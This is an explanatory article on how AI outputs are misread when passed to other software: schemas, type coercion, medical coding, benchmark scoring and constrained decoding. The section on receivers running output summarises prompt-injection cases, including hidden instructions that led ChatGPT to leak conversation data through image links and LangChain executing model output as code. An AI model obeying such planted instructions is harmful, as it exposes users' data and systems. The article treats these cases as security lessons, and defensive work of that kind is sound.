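# How AI Outputs Are Misread When They Pass Into Other Software

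## How can the next system misread what a model wrote?

Language models are AI systems that produce text. At first they wrote mostly for people, but much of their output now goes to other software. A database stores it, a billing program calculates charges from it, or a second model uses it as input. The upstream system produces an output, the downstream system receives it and acts on it, and the transfer between them is a handoff. A misreading happens when the downstream system acts on a meaning that the output did not have when it left the upstream system. An output that was already wrong when the model produced it is a different fault, although one incident can involve both, and they tend to look the same to whoever finds the damage.

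A person who is told "it's probably the fuse" at least hears the "probably", but a program receives that word only if someone has designed its input to include it.

### What arrives at the other end

A model might write, "Oslo should reach about 30 °C tomorrow if the wind stays in the south, going by the national forecast." If this is passed on as prose, another language model can work with it directly, but an ordinary program has to search the text for a pattern, such as a number in front of a degree sign, and it skips the rest.

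Most programs therefore take named fields as input, usually in a format called JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines the parts of JSON as strings (pieces of text), numbers, true, false, null (an explicit "nothing"), lists, and objects, which pair names with values. The forecast might become `{"location": "Oslo", "unit": "C", "value": 30}`. Model output in this format is called structured output. It is still only text until a parser, a program that recognises the brackets, names and values, turns it into data that other code can use.

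The third form is a tool call, which a model uses to start an operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a call to a developer's own tool consists of the tool's name and a JSON object of arguments, which the developer's application extracts and uses to run the operation. A tool that sends out heat warnings could take the same three values, Oslo, C and 30, and the call would send alerts to people's phones. The model receives a description of the tool and later its result, but never the code behind it, so it fills in "value" without seeing how the code will use the number. The code, in turn, receives the number without the sentence that would explain it. Anthropic also tells developers that if they are writing a text search to pull a decision out of a model's prose, the decision should have been a tool call. This is good engineering advice, and following it moves more meaning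 out of sentences and into fields.

The description that both sides share is a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a piece of data must have and what type of value each may hold. The common language for writing schemas is JSON Schema, which is still going through the internet's standards process (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026, *JSON Schema*). It treats every field as optional unless the developer lists it as required, and data that lacks a required field fails the check. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to a feature that holds a model's output to a schema, sets stricter rules. Developers must mark every field as required and forbid any field that the schema does not name. Some systems enforce a schema while the model is still writing, through constrained decoding, which blocks every word fragment that would break the schema. The ban on extra fields means that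 a model cannot add a new field for a caveat, such as a note about the wind. The caveat has to fit inside an existing text field or be left out.

### Five things an output carries

The content of the Oslo sentence is a place and a temperature. The value 30 has a type, number, and a unit, degrees Celsius. Two hedges, "should" and "about", express the sentence's degree of certainty; a hedge is a word or phrase that signals less than full commitment. The conditions are that the day is tomorrow and the wind is southerly. The origin is the national forecast, as retold by a model.

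OpenAI gives an example schema for weather data with only three fields: location, unit and value. The description of the value field is "The actual temperature value in the location". If the Oslo sentence goes through that schema, its hedged, conditional forecast comes out as an actual temperature. The result is schema-valid, meaning it has the required fields and the right types, and no automatic check on it will fail.

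Programs commonly check at most the first two things, and those only in part. The weather schema can require the value to be a number between −130 and 130 and the unit to be F or C, but it will accept 30 F, which is below freezing, as readily as 30 C. JSON Schema's guide *What is a schema?* explains that a schema describes the "surface structure" of data, and that complicated data will probably also need its meaning checked by code in a general-purpose programming language. Somebody has to write those checks for each application, and they can test only the data that arrived. A program can reject a forecast whose date field holds yesterday's date, for example, but it can't detect that an "if" is missing when nobody made a field for it.

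Developers can add fields for certainty, conditions and origin. Medicine has had fields for certainty for years, so it is a good place to see what happens to a sentence as it passes between systems.

### From a sentence to the number two

Suppose a physician signs a hospital discharge note whose closing line, drafted by a model, reads "Possible pneumonia; pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded." A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Elsewhere, the note records that the patient had an X-ray but not the CT scan that would show a clot, which is why an embolism has not been ruled out. Four programs then process the line in turn. This sequence is invented, but the medical coding rules in it are those now in force in the United States.

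| Step | What the next system gets | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by a second model | "Pneumonia, possible pulmonary embolism" | The hedge on pneumonia; the missing CT scan |
| JSON | `{"diagnoses": ["pneumonia", "pulmonary embolism"]}` | The other hedge; who wrote the line and who signed it |
| Coded diagnosis list | One code for each disease | The wording, and with it any hint that the two might be rival explanations |
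| Rule that counts serious lung diagnoses | 2 | Which diseases they were |

The summary is bad because the second model wrote something that the note does not support. That counts as an upstream error, even though it will cause problems in a later program.

The JSON step drops the word "possible" because a list of disease names has nowhere to record it. FHIR, a standard from the standards body HL7 that many health systems use to exchange records, has a field for this, called `verificationStatus`. Its permitted values include "provisional", for a tentative diagnosis that is still a candidate, and "differential", for one of a set of potential diagnoses that typically exclude each other. Either would have preserved most of what the physician signed. But a draft of the standard's sixth release makes this field optional, while requiring the field for whether a condition is active, in remission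 or resolved. A valid record must therefore give the pneumonia's current state, even if only as "unknown", but it can omit whether the diagnosis is confirmed.

Then comes the coding, and here the hedge disappears by rule. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from two agencies of the US health department, govern how hospitals turn diagnoses into standard codes. For an inpatient whose diagnosis at discharge is "possible", "probable", "still to be ruled out" or something similar, the instruction is to "code the condition as if it existed or was established". So if the summary and the JSON had kept every hedge, the coder would have removed them at this point, and correctly. CMS and NCHS give a reason: the tests and first treatment for a suspected disease correspond closely to those for an established one. As a record of what the hospital had to do, the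 code is fair. (For HIV the guidelines make an exception and allow only confirmed cases.)

A second field on the hospital's claim makes the entry look even more certain. Hospitals mark whether each coded condition was present on admission, and the options include "unknown" and "clinically undetermined". Programmers would call these escape values, permitted answers for when the evidence doesn't settle the question. They apply only to when the condition began, and for most diagnoses the claim has no way to express doubt about whether the patient had the condition at all. If the physicians already suspected pneumonia when the patient arrived, and it is still only "possible" at discharge, the hospital marks it Y, for present.

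Outpatient clinics follow the opposite rule. CMS and NCHS forbid clinic coders to record a "suspected" or "questionable" diagnosis and tell them to code what is certain, such as the symptoms. With its hedges intact, the same sentence therefore yields two diseases in a hospital and none in a clinic. But a coder, or a coding program, has to see the hedge to know to leave the disease off the list. Once the JSON step has removed the hedges, the clinic also records two diseases.

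The last program correctly counts two entries, but the physician may have been thinking of one illness with two possible explanations.

### Three faults that look alike

The hospital's coded list is a correct record of what the hospital investigated and treated, under the guidelines used to produce it, but the counting rule uses it as a record of what the patient had. Nothing needs correcting in how the list is produced, so the fix has to be made in the system that receives the list or in the information sent with it.

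A schema can also leave the model with no true answer to give. Suppose the schema had a required field for the confirmed diagnosis, and the field accepted only values from a fixed list (an enum, in programming terms) of pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure. The note confirms none of them, so every schema-valid answer would be false. OpenAI states in its guide that the model will return a value for each field, and warns that the model may hallucinate, or invent content, to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to the fields. The guide suggests either letting a field hold null or instructing the model to return empty values when the input does not suit the task, but both depend on the developer foreseeing the problem. The result looks like an ordinary model error from downstream, and the output is indeed false when it leaves the model, but a better model would not help much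 because the schema allows no true answer.

In the remaining fault, an output is wrong from the start and comes to look more reliable as it passes through other systems. Suppose nothing in the patient's case pointed to an embolism, but the draft mentioned one and the physician signed it anyway. After coding, the mistake appears in the record in the same format as diagnoses that physicians confirmed. A model that summarises the record next year may write "history of pulmonary embolism". Someone who then finds the embolism in the summary, the code list and the claim may take them for three sources that agree, when all three come from the same mistaken line in the draft.

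*The Invisible Handshake*, a May 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala published by United Nations University, discusses people who paste one model's answer into another for a second opinion. Marwala calls the result "a form of knowledge laundering", in which each transfer loses uncertainty, context and origin, and the second model's polish is mistaken for independent confirmation. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay does not measure it, and the support it offers is too weak for its unqualified claim that a receiving model does not scrutinise its input.

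### Before language models

The same kind of misreading happens between programs that don't use AI. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of a spacecraft to a ground program that reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds and underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter came within an estimated 57 kilometres of Mars, when it needed to stay at least 80 kilometres away to survive. Format errors had kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight, and once engineers fixed the format, the wrong unit went into the trajectory calculations. The ground program was at fault because it broke the specification, but nothing in the files' format showed that the unit was wrong.

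Receiving software can change data that was correct when it arrived, as Microsoft Excel does when it turns the gene symbol SEPT2 into "2-Sep" and MARCH1 into "1-Mar". Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) reported these errors in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, twelve years after the problem was first described. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found them in 3,436 (30.9%) of 11,117 genomics articles with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020, with no real decline after 2016. By then the committee that names human genes had decided to rename the genes, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1.

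## How do parsers and type conversion change what an output says?

Excel turns gene names into dates because it converts anything that looks like a date, and most people who type "1-Mar" want a date. Programs that receive JSON often convert values too. Model output often contains small format errors, and a program that tolerates them stops less often. But libraries differ in which errors they tolerate and how they interpret them, so two programs can get different values from the same output.

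### One record, two receivers

Suppose a model passes the Oslo forecast to a heat-warning system, but holds the alert back for now:

```
{"alert": 9007199254740993, "value": "30", "send": "false",
 "caveat": "only if the wind stays southerly"}
```

Two programs receive this record. The first is in Python and checks the data with Pydantic, a popular validation library. Its schema defines "alert" as a whole number, "value" as a number, and "send" as true or false. The second is in JavaScript and uses the language's built-in JSON parser without a schema.

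| Field | Python, with Pydantic's default settings | JavaScript, with no schema |
|---|---|---|
| alert | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 |
| value | The number 30 | The text "30"; adding a correction of 2 gives "302" |
| send | False, so no alert goes out | The text "false", which counts as true, so the alert goes out |
| caveat | Gone | Still there, if any code looks for it |

Neither program reports an error. The model did make a small mistake by putting false in quotation marks, because the schema asked for JSON's own true or false, which are written without them. Still, anyone who read `"send": "false"` would know not to send the alert.

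The Python program reads "send" correctly through type coercion, the automatic conversion of a value to the type the receiver expects. Verma (2026) notes in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that Pydantic's default mode allows this and ignores extra fields. That mode converts the text "false", "no" or "off" to the Boolean value false. In JavaScript, any text that isn't empty counts as true when code tests it, even "false". Python's own conversion function, `bool`, works the same way, so a Python program that converted the field with `bool` instead of Pydantic would also send the alert.

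Coercion can also damage a value that was sent correctly. Bray's JSON standard does not allow a number to start with a zero, so the Oslo postcode 0150 must be sent as text. If the receiver's schema declares postcodes as numbers, coercion changes the text to 150, the same problem as with the gene names.

The alert number changed because JavaScript normally stores numbers in double precision, a format with room for 53 binary digits. It can hold every whole number exactly up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just above that it can hold only even numbers, so a number ending in 993 becomes one ending in 992. An identification number that is off by one may belong to somebody else. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015), which sets out a stricter version of JSON, warns that programs using double precision will agree exactly on whole numbers only if they are below 2⁵³ in size. It recommends sending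 numbers outside that range as text, but they can still change if the receiver converts the text back into a double-precision number.

The Python program also deletes the caveat because the schema has no field of that name. Ignoring unknown fields is a common and sensible policy, since it lets a sender add a field without breaking older receivers. It suits fields that only add information, but a caveat changes how to read the other fields. Without it, the receiver has a different forecast, of 30 degrees regardless of the wind.

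OpenAI's strict schemas prevent the model from adding such a field, but here the model can write the caveat and the receiver discards it. This is worse for accident investigators, because the log of the model's output contains a warning that never reached the program that acted.

### Commas, dates and repeated names

In Norway, 2,5 means two and a half. JSON allows only a point in a decimal number and uses commas to separate items. `{"value": 2,5}` therefore fails to parse, but `[2,5]` parses without an error as a list of two numbers. If the model sends "2,5" as text, the result depends on the receiver's conversion code. One common JavaScript function stops at the comma and returns 2, while code that removes commas as thousands separators returns 25.

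Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found an error of this kind in the scoring of a well-known test, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. The scoring function looks for a phrase such as "Answer:", deletes all commas after it, takes the last number and removes any zeros at the end of a decimal. Three ways of writing a number in a French reply show what happens:

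| The reply ends with | Meaning | The function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | Two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | Two thousand | 000 |
| 12,00 | Twelve | 1200 |

When Peter and colleagues changed only how answers were extracted from the replies, GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, went from 45.2% to 86.4% in Bengali, mainly because it had written its answers in Bengali numerals. The lower score had made the model look worse at maths in Bengali than it was. Mistranslated questions explained much of the remaining gap between languages. With both problems fixed, GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. The new extraction function takes the last number in the reply and applies some rules for zeros, and Peter and colleagues concede that it is still easy to construct cases where it fails.

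JSON has no date type, so programs send dates as text or numbers and must agree separately on how to read them. "03/04/2026" is 4 March to an American program and 3 April to most European ones. The wrong reading causes an error only when the day is above 12, so a test that uses a date early in the month may miss the problem. Numeric dates usually count the time since the start of 1970, but some systems count in seconds and others in milliseconds. A program that expects milliseconds but receives seconds will read a date in late 2026 as one in January 1970.

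Units have the same weakness, as the Mars orbiter showed. In Indian English, a large sum may be written as "19,000 crore", where a crore is ten million. Code that extracts only the number returns a valid value that is ten million times too small.

A record can also contain the same name twice, as in `{"value": 30, "value": 24}`, which a model might write if it revised a figure partway through. Bray's standard advises against this but does not forbid it, and describes how receiving software behaves as "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return both. If one program checks the record and another acts on it, the first may check 30 while the second uses 24.

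The problem of repeated names in JSON has been known since at least 2013. *JSON Lesson* (2013), a post on Bray's blog, compared three definitions of JSON: one did not address repeated names, one advised against them, and the JavaScript standard had the last value overwrite the earlier ones. Crockford's *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) proposed that parsers reject records with repeated names or, failing that, always take the last value, and cited security as one reason. Crockford wrote the earlier internet standard for JSON, but the 2017 standard still only describes how parsers handle repeated names. In October 2025 a reader reported that its wording contradicts a parallel standard, and RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected one day later. Bray's stricter I-JSON forbids repeated names, but only for senders and receivers that have adopted it.

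Parsing can also lose the order of items. JSON lists are ordered but objects are not, and only some parsers expose the order of an object's fields to the program. If a model ranks three diagnoses by writing the most likely one first, the ranking is kept in a list but may be lost in an object.

### What the code fences hid

A model can get all of this right and still fail because of what it writes around the data. Chat models often put code between two rows of three backticks. This code fence makes the code display neatly in a chat window, but valid JSON can't start with a backtick. Bray's standard permits parsers to accept text that isn't JSON, so some receivers remove the fence and others stop.

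Verma measured how often this happens when developers describe a schema in the prompt and check the reply afterwards. In August 2026, Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions from two public sets, one on general knowledge and one on company finances. For each question, a model identified the people, places and other entities, then gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer with a confidence score. Each of these three steps had its own schema, and the prompts specified JSON only, with no code fence. When Pydantic rejected a reply, the program sent the error message back to the model and asked again, up to three times.

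Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and 681 of the failed replies began with a code fence. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of those 681 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced the other 41. The overall failure rate was 28.2%, but it falls to 9.3% when Haiku is excluded, so the totals are a poor guide to models in general. Most of GPT-4o's 40 rejected replies contained the schema itself instead of data.

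Verma then removed the fences and ran the check again. Only 48.0% of the 681 replies passed. In 327 of the 354 that failed, the next error was a text field that exceeded its length limit. The parser had stopped at the fence before reaching the fields, so the message sent back to the model reported a parse error but not the length problem.

This affected the retries. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had a fence and failed. Retries produced a valid reply in 451 cases. The other 24 ended with a length error in a field that had been too long since the first attempt. In 23 of these, the model received the length error only once before the retries ran out. Verma suggests checking the text inside the fence before writing the error message, but did not test whether this helps.

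The hidden errors also distort comparisons between prompts. When the prompt included an example of correct and incorrect formatting, fences fell from 49.0% of Haiku's attempts to 25.0%, and visible length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. It looks as if the new prompt made the model wordier. But once Verma included the length errors under the fences, the rates were 37.8% and 36.9%. (The groups differed in size and in their questions, so this says little about which prompt is better.)

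A loop that retries until the output is valid selects for whatever the validator checks. Here that meant replies with no code fence, short text fields and identifiers that begin with a letter, but a reply can meet all these requirements and still be wrong. Some of the requirements may even remove meaning. One schema had a 250-character limit for notes on how well the collected facts covered the question, and eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes exceeded it, at 251 to 315 characters. To pass, the model has to shorten the note, and it could easily do so by cutting a qualification. Verma did not examine what the shorter notes left out.

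The rule for identifiers had a similar effect. One model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, which the schema rejected because it starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task gave no rule for renaming such addresses. Two runs could easily give the same building different names, and a database would then list it as two buildings.

Verma found no type errors in the data but may have missed some, because Pydantic's default mode would have converted a "30" in quotation marks to a number without recording a failure. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps with valid data, but the experiment did not check whether the content was correct. It also did not test constrained decoding or the vendors' own structured-output features.

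### Right answers that scored as wrong

Misreadings are hard to count in ordinary use because few people compare the original output with how the receiving program interpreted it. They are easier to count in benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability. A scoring program extracts the answer from a model's reply and compares it with a reference answer, and researchers can later check the extracted answer against the original reply.

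*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how extracting answers by pattern affects the scores of 36 models on 15 tasks. The researchers asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which a program extracted by searching for that pattern. They compared the program's verdicts with those of a language model that had agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. In the detailed results, which cover 13 models, pattern-based scores were 12 to 31 percentage points too low on tasks that asked for an answer from a passage, and 5 to 30 points too low in maths. On multiple-choice questions the error ranged from almost nothing to 24 points, enough to move Qwen3 32B down about 18 places in the ranking.

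These losses had two causes. Llama 3 70B lost 30 points in maths, almost all because the program could not find an answer in the format it expected. Gemma 3 27B lost 29 points on the passage tasks, where the program extracted nearly every answer but often failed to match correct answers that were wordier than the reference.

A program that scores multiple-choice answers needs one letter, but a reply may mention several. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including one whose scorer took the first option letter in the reply. A model that answered with explanations scored 48 points below its peers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last letter instead. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of the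 rejected options. On one test this created a false advantage of 29.8 points for the researchers' own fine-tuned model, and they believed the result and wrote it up before they found the bug.

The audit by Berriche and colleagues found some very large scoring errors. One benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it returned an error message to every request. The scorer searched the error messages for option letters, found a few, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On another task, the scorer left unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma 4 scored 100% after giving only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. These cases are extreme. Changing only the extraction rule moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points.

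A scorer can also count unreadable answers as wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an extractor that could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest incorrect. Neither design includes a result for "the program could not read this", which is the only accurate description of what happened.

An answer's position can also affect how it is scored. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tested models on problems from a linguistics olympiad, matched answers to the reference by position, so a missing line could cause the correct answers after it to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

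A low score can also mean that the model or the test was wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 56 questions from PHYBench, a set of physics problems, on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicists found the model at fault in 3, the question or its reference answer in 13, and the grader in 40. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit because it compares how expressions are written.

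Some of these errors get into training, where a checker decides which answers a model learns to repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) found that the usual reasons for wrongful rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation. Checkers also accept wrong answers. The review describes one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

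Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice, even though it can mark correct answers wrong. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, once by strict text matching and once with another model as judge. The two rankings had no significant correlation. Under strict matching, for example, the correct answer "19,000 crore" scores zero because the reference says "Rs. 19,000 crore". Pall points out that the strict score is still the right one for anyone who plans to feed the output into an equally strict program. If a payment system rejects answers without "Rs.", its owner needs to know how often a model leaves it out.

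### When the receiver runs the output

It is more dangerous for receiving software to treat an output as instructions than to misread it as data. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, covers systems that pass a model's output to other components without enough checking. The receiving component may be a web browser, a database or a system shell (which runs typed commands).

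The error can happen without an attacker. Database queries mark the start and end of a piece of text with quotation marks. Suppose a program builds a query by pasting a surname from the model between two single quotation marks, and the surname is O'Brien. The apostrophe ends the text after the O, and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. Usually the query fails, but an attacker who can influence what the model writes can choose what comes after the apostrophe.

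Browsers have a similar problem with markup, the codes that tell them to display an image or run a script. OWASP's references include a published case involving the web version of ChatGPT. An attacker could hide instructions in text that a user copied into the chat, and these led the model to write an image link with parts of the conversation in its address. When the web page displayed the link as an image, the browser had to request it from the attacker's server, and the request included those parts of the conversation.

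In another case, an arithmetic component of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, asked the model to write out a calculation and then ran the reply as Python code. Anyone who could influence the prompt could get the component to run something other than arithmetic. The public vulnerability catalogue lists this flaw as CVE-2023-29374.

Both cases also involve an upstream fault, since the attacker first changed what the model wrote. The fault in the receiving software was that it let that text send data or run code. One of OWASP's scenarios involves no misreading. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the database executes it correctly. The mistake is that the model had permission to delete tables.

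JSON has had a version of this risk from the start. Its syntax comes from JavaScript, so a JavaScript program can read most JSON by running it as code. Bray's standard calls this generally an unacceptable security risk, because the text could contain commands along with the data.

A schema gives little protection, since a field that accepts text will normally accept a script as well as a surname. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose input might be hostile. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database doesn't read the apostrophe in O'Brien as part of the command. For other receivers, it recommends encoding the output, which means rewriting special characters so that the receiver displays or stores them instead of acting on them. Which characters are special depends on the destination,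 so text that is harmless in a database may still run as a script when a web page later displays it. Developers therefore have to encode the output at each handoff, rather than once when the model finishes writing.

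## Does output that fits the schema say the right thing?

Developers can prevent nearly all the format errors in Verma's experiment by enforcing the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. A reply then can't begin with a code fence or put text in a number field. But constrained decoding checks only the form of the output, and it sometimes changes which answer the model gives.

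### How blocking a word can change the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the procedure:

1. The software compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which programmers call masking.
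2. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It picks a token from the rescaled probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

If p is the model's probability for a token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that position, the new probability q is:

```
q = p / Z    for an allowed token
q = 0        for a blocked token
```

This keeps the relative odds of the allowed tokens at each position. Its weakness is that the software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it.

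Suppose a clinic sorts patients' messages with a field that accepts two values, "Not urgent" and "Very urgent". One message is vague, and the model is inclined to write "Not sure". It gives "Not" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "Very" 0.1. After "Not", the word "urgent" has a probability of only 0.01, because "sure" takes nearly all the rest. After "Very", "urgent" has a probability of 0.9. (The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.)

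| | "Not urgent" | "Very urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the whole value | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Share, counting only valid values | 9% | 91% |
| Share under constrained decoding | 90% | 10% |

"Not" and "Very" can each begin a valid value, so the software blocks neither, and "Not" comes out 90% of the time. The software then blocks "sure", which leaves only "urgent", and rescaling raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.01 to 1. The field contains a definite "Not urgent", although the model gave "Very urgent" ten times the probability. Developers can set the software to always take the most likely token, in which case the result is "Not urgent" every time.

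This fault arises in the upstream system because the output is already misleading when it leaves, but a better-informed model might still produce it. The clinic's software receives no sign that the model was about to write "sure".

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. Under constrained decoding, the probability of a valid output is the model's own probability for it divided by the product of the Z values at each position, where Z is the total probability the model gives to valid next tokens. For "Not urgent" that is 0.009 / (1 × 0.01), or 0.9. Dividing by Z favours outputs with a small Z at some position, which are the ones the model was least likely to finish in a valid way. Where Z is close to 1 at every position, constrained decoding changes almost nothing.

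The idea comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) credits them with showing that constrained decoding does not preserve the model's distribution, and with working out how to correct for this. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) had earlier described masking as a greedy method that can get stuck and produce unnatural text.

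The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from there without the schema constraint, would produce a valid output. In the clinic example this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "Not" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "Very", which restores the 9 to 91 split. For real outputs nobody can calculate that chance exactly, because there are too many possible continuations. Park and colleagues estimated it by sampling repeatedly, which can take thousands of samples. Generating whole replies and discarding the invalid ones also gives the right proportions, but the clinic example would need about ten attempts per usable answer.

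Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, describe an approximation that needs less computation. They trained a small additional model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each set of format rules. In tests on logical formulas and database queries, their method took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking and brought the results, on average, four to five times closer to the model's own distribution over valid outputs, by a standard measure. Closeness to that distribution doesn't show whether the answers were right.

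### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether structured output also makes models worse at reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models on school maths, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking shuffled objects. Scores generally fell when the models had to use a format such as JSON, and stricter formats usually lowered them more. On classification tasks, JSON output did about as well as prose, and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

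Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model writes from start to finish, it produced the answer before any of the reasoning. The reasoning that followed could not affect the answer, but a program or person reading the record would probably treat it as the basis for the answer.

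Later in 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that works on structured generation. One of the JSON prompts had told the model to use "the tool" without saying which tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on each: 78% against 77% in maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The company has an interest in this result, and the four-point gain on last letters is only six questions out of 150. The rerun is good evidence that a poor prompt caused much of the loss in accuracy on that model, but weak evidence that structure improves reasoning.

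Kurt also rescored one set of prose replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded. Changing only the parser raised the score from 35% to 61%, a bigger difference than many of the disputed format effects.

The more recent studies separate two possible causes of the damage, asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it through constrained decoding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking caused most of the damage. This limits how much can be achieved by the correction in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, an earlier paper that D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also worked on. Reddy and colleagues found instead that enforcement caused most of the damage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models and also found that enforcement mattered more, but mainly for one of them.

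| Study | Models | Accuracy change from asking | Further loss from enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3 | 3.9 points lost on average | 1.6 points on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six open models, all Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 | 0.2 to 5.2 points lost | 9 to 28 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B | Between 5.7 lost and 3.4 gained | 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points |

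Differences between the models probably explain much of the disagreement. Enforcement reduced performance very little for Qwen3-8B and a great deal for Llama-3.1-8B, and Reddy and colleagues used the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. If a model would naturally open with "OK" or "The", a curly bracket has a low probability, so Z is small and forcing the bracket has a large effect. A model with more training on JSON would be more likely to write the bracket anyway. This is a guess, because the studies also used different tasks and schemas.

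Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing when they enforced JSON, but lost 59 points in maths when they enforced XML, another common format. In the answer field it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This is a valid value for a text field, so a program that checked only the format would have stored it as the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

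They also found almost no loss in newer closed models when the prompt merely asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on average. But Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that the same model fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON. Fan's schema was much more demanding, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that were cut off at the length limit. This is a real problem for anyone using the same settings, but it is weak evidence about whether JSON interferes with reasoning.

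GPT-4o mini's result is better evidence for interference, because its score fell 28 points even when Fan allowed replies four times as long and none were cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score did not fall on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

Fan concludes that formats hurt when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. This is plausible but hard to use for prediction, since Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate without JSON, yet JSON affected them completely differently. Fan also cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

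The studies agree much more about what helps, which is letting the model reason before it fills in the fields. When Lee and colleagues had open models answer in prose and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Reddy and colleagues raised a very small model's accuracy on school maths from 15% to 39% by having it write an unconstrained draft before the constrained output. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the schema had room only for an answer. Under constrained decoding without a draft, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it correctly answered 14.

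Tool calls can leave even less room for reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored 60% on Fan's maths problems when it answered in prose, but 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a tool call, because it usually wrote only the call's arguments. When it could choose, it used the tool for only 8 of 100 problems.

Writing in prose first also adds a handoff, because the second call selects which parts of the draft go into the fields. The maths tests scored only the final answer, so they can't show whether the conversion dropped a caveat.

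### Instructions inside the schema

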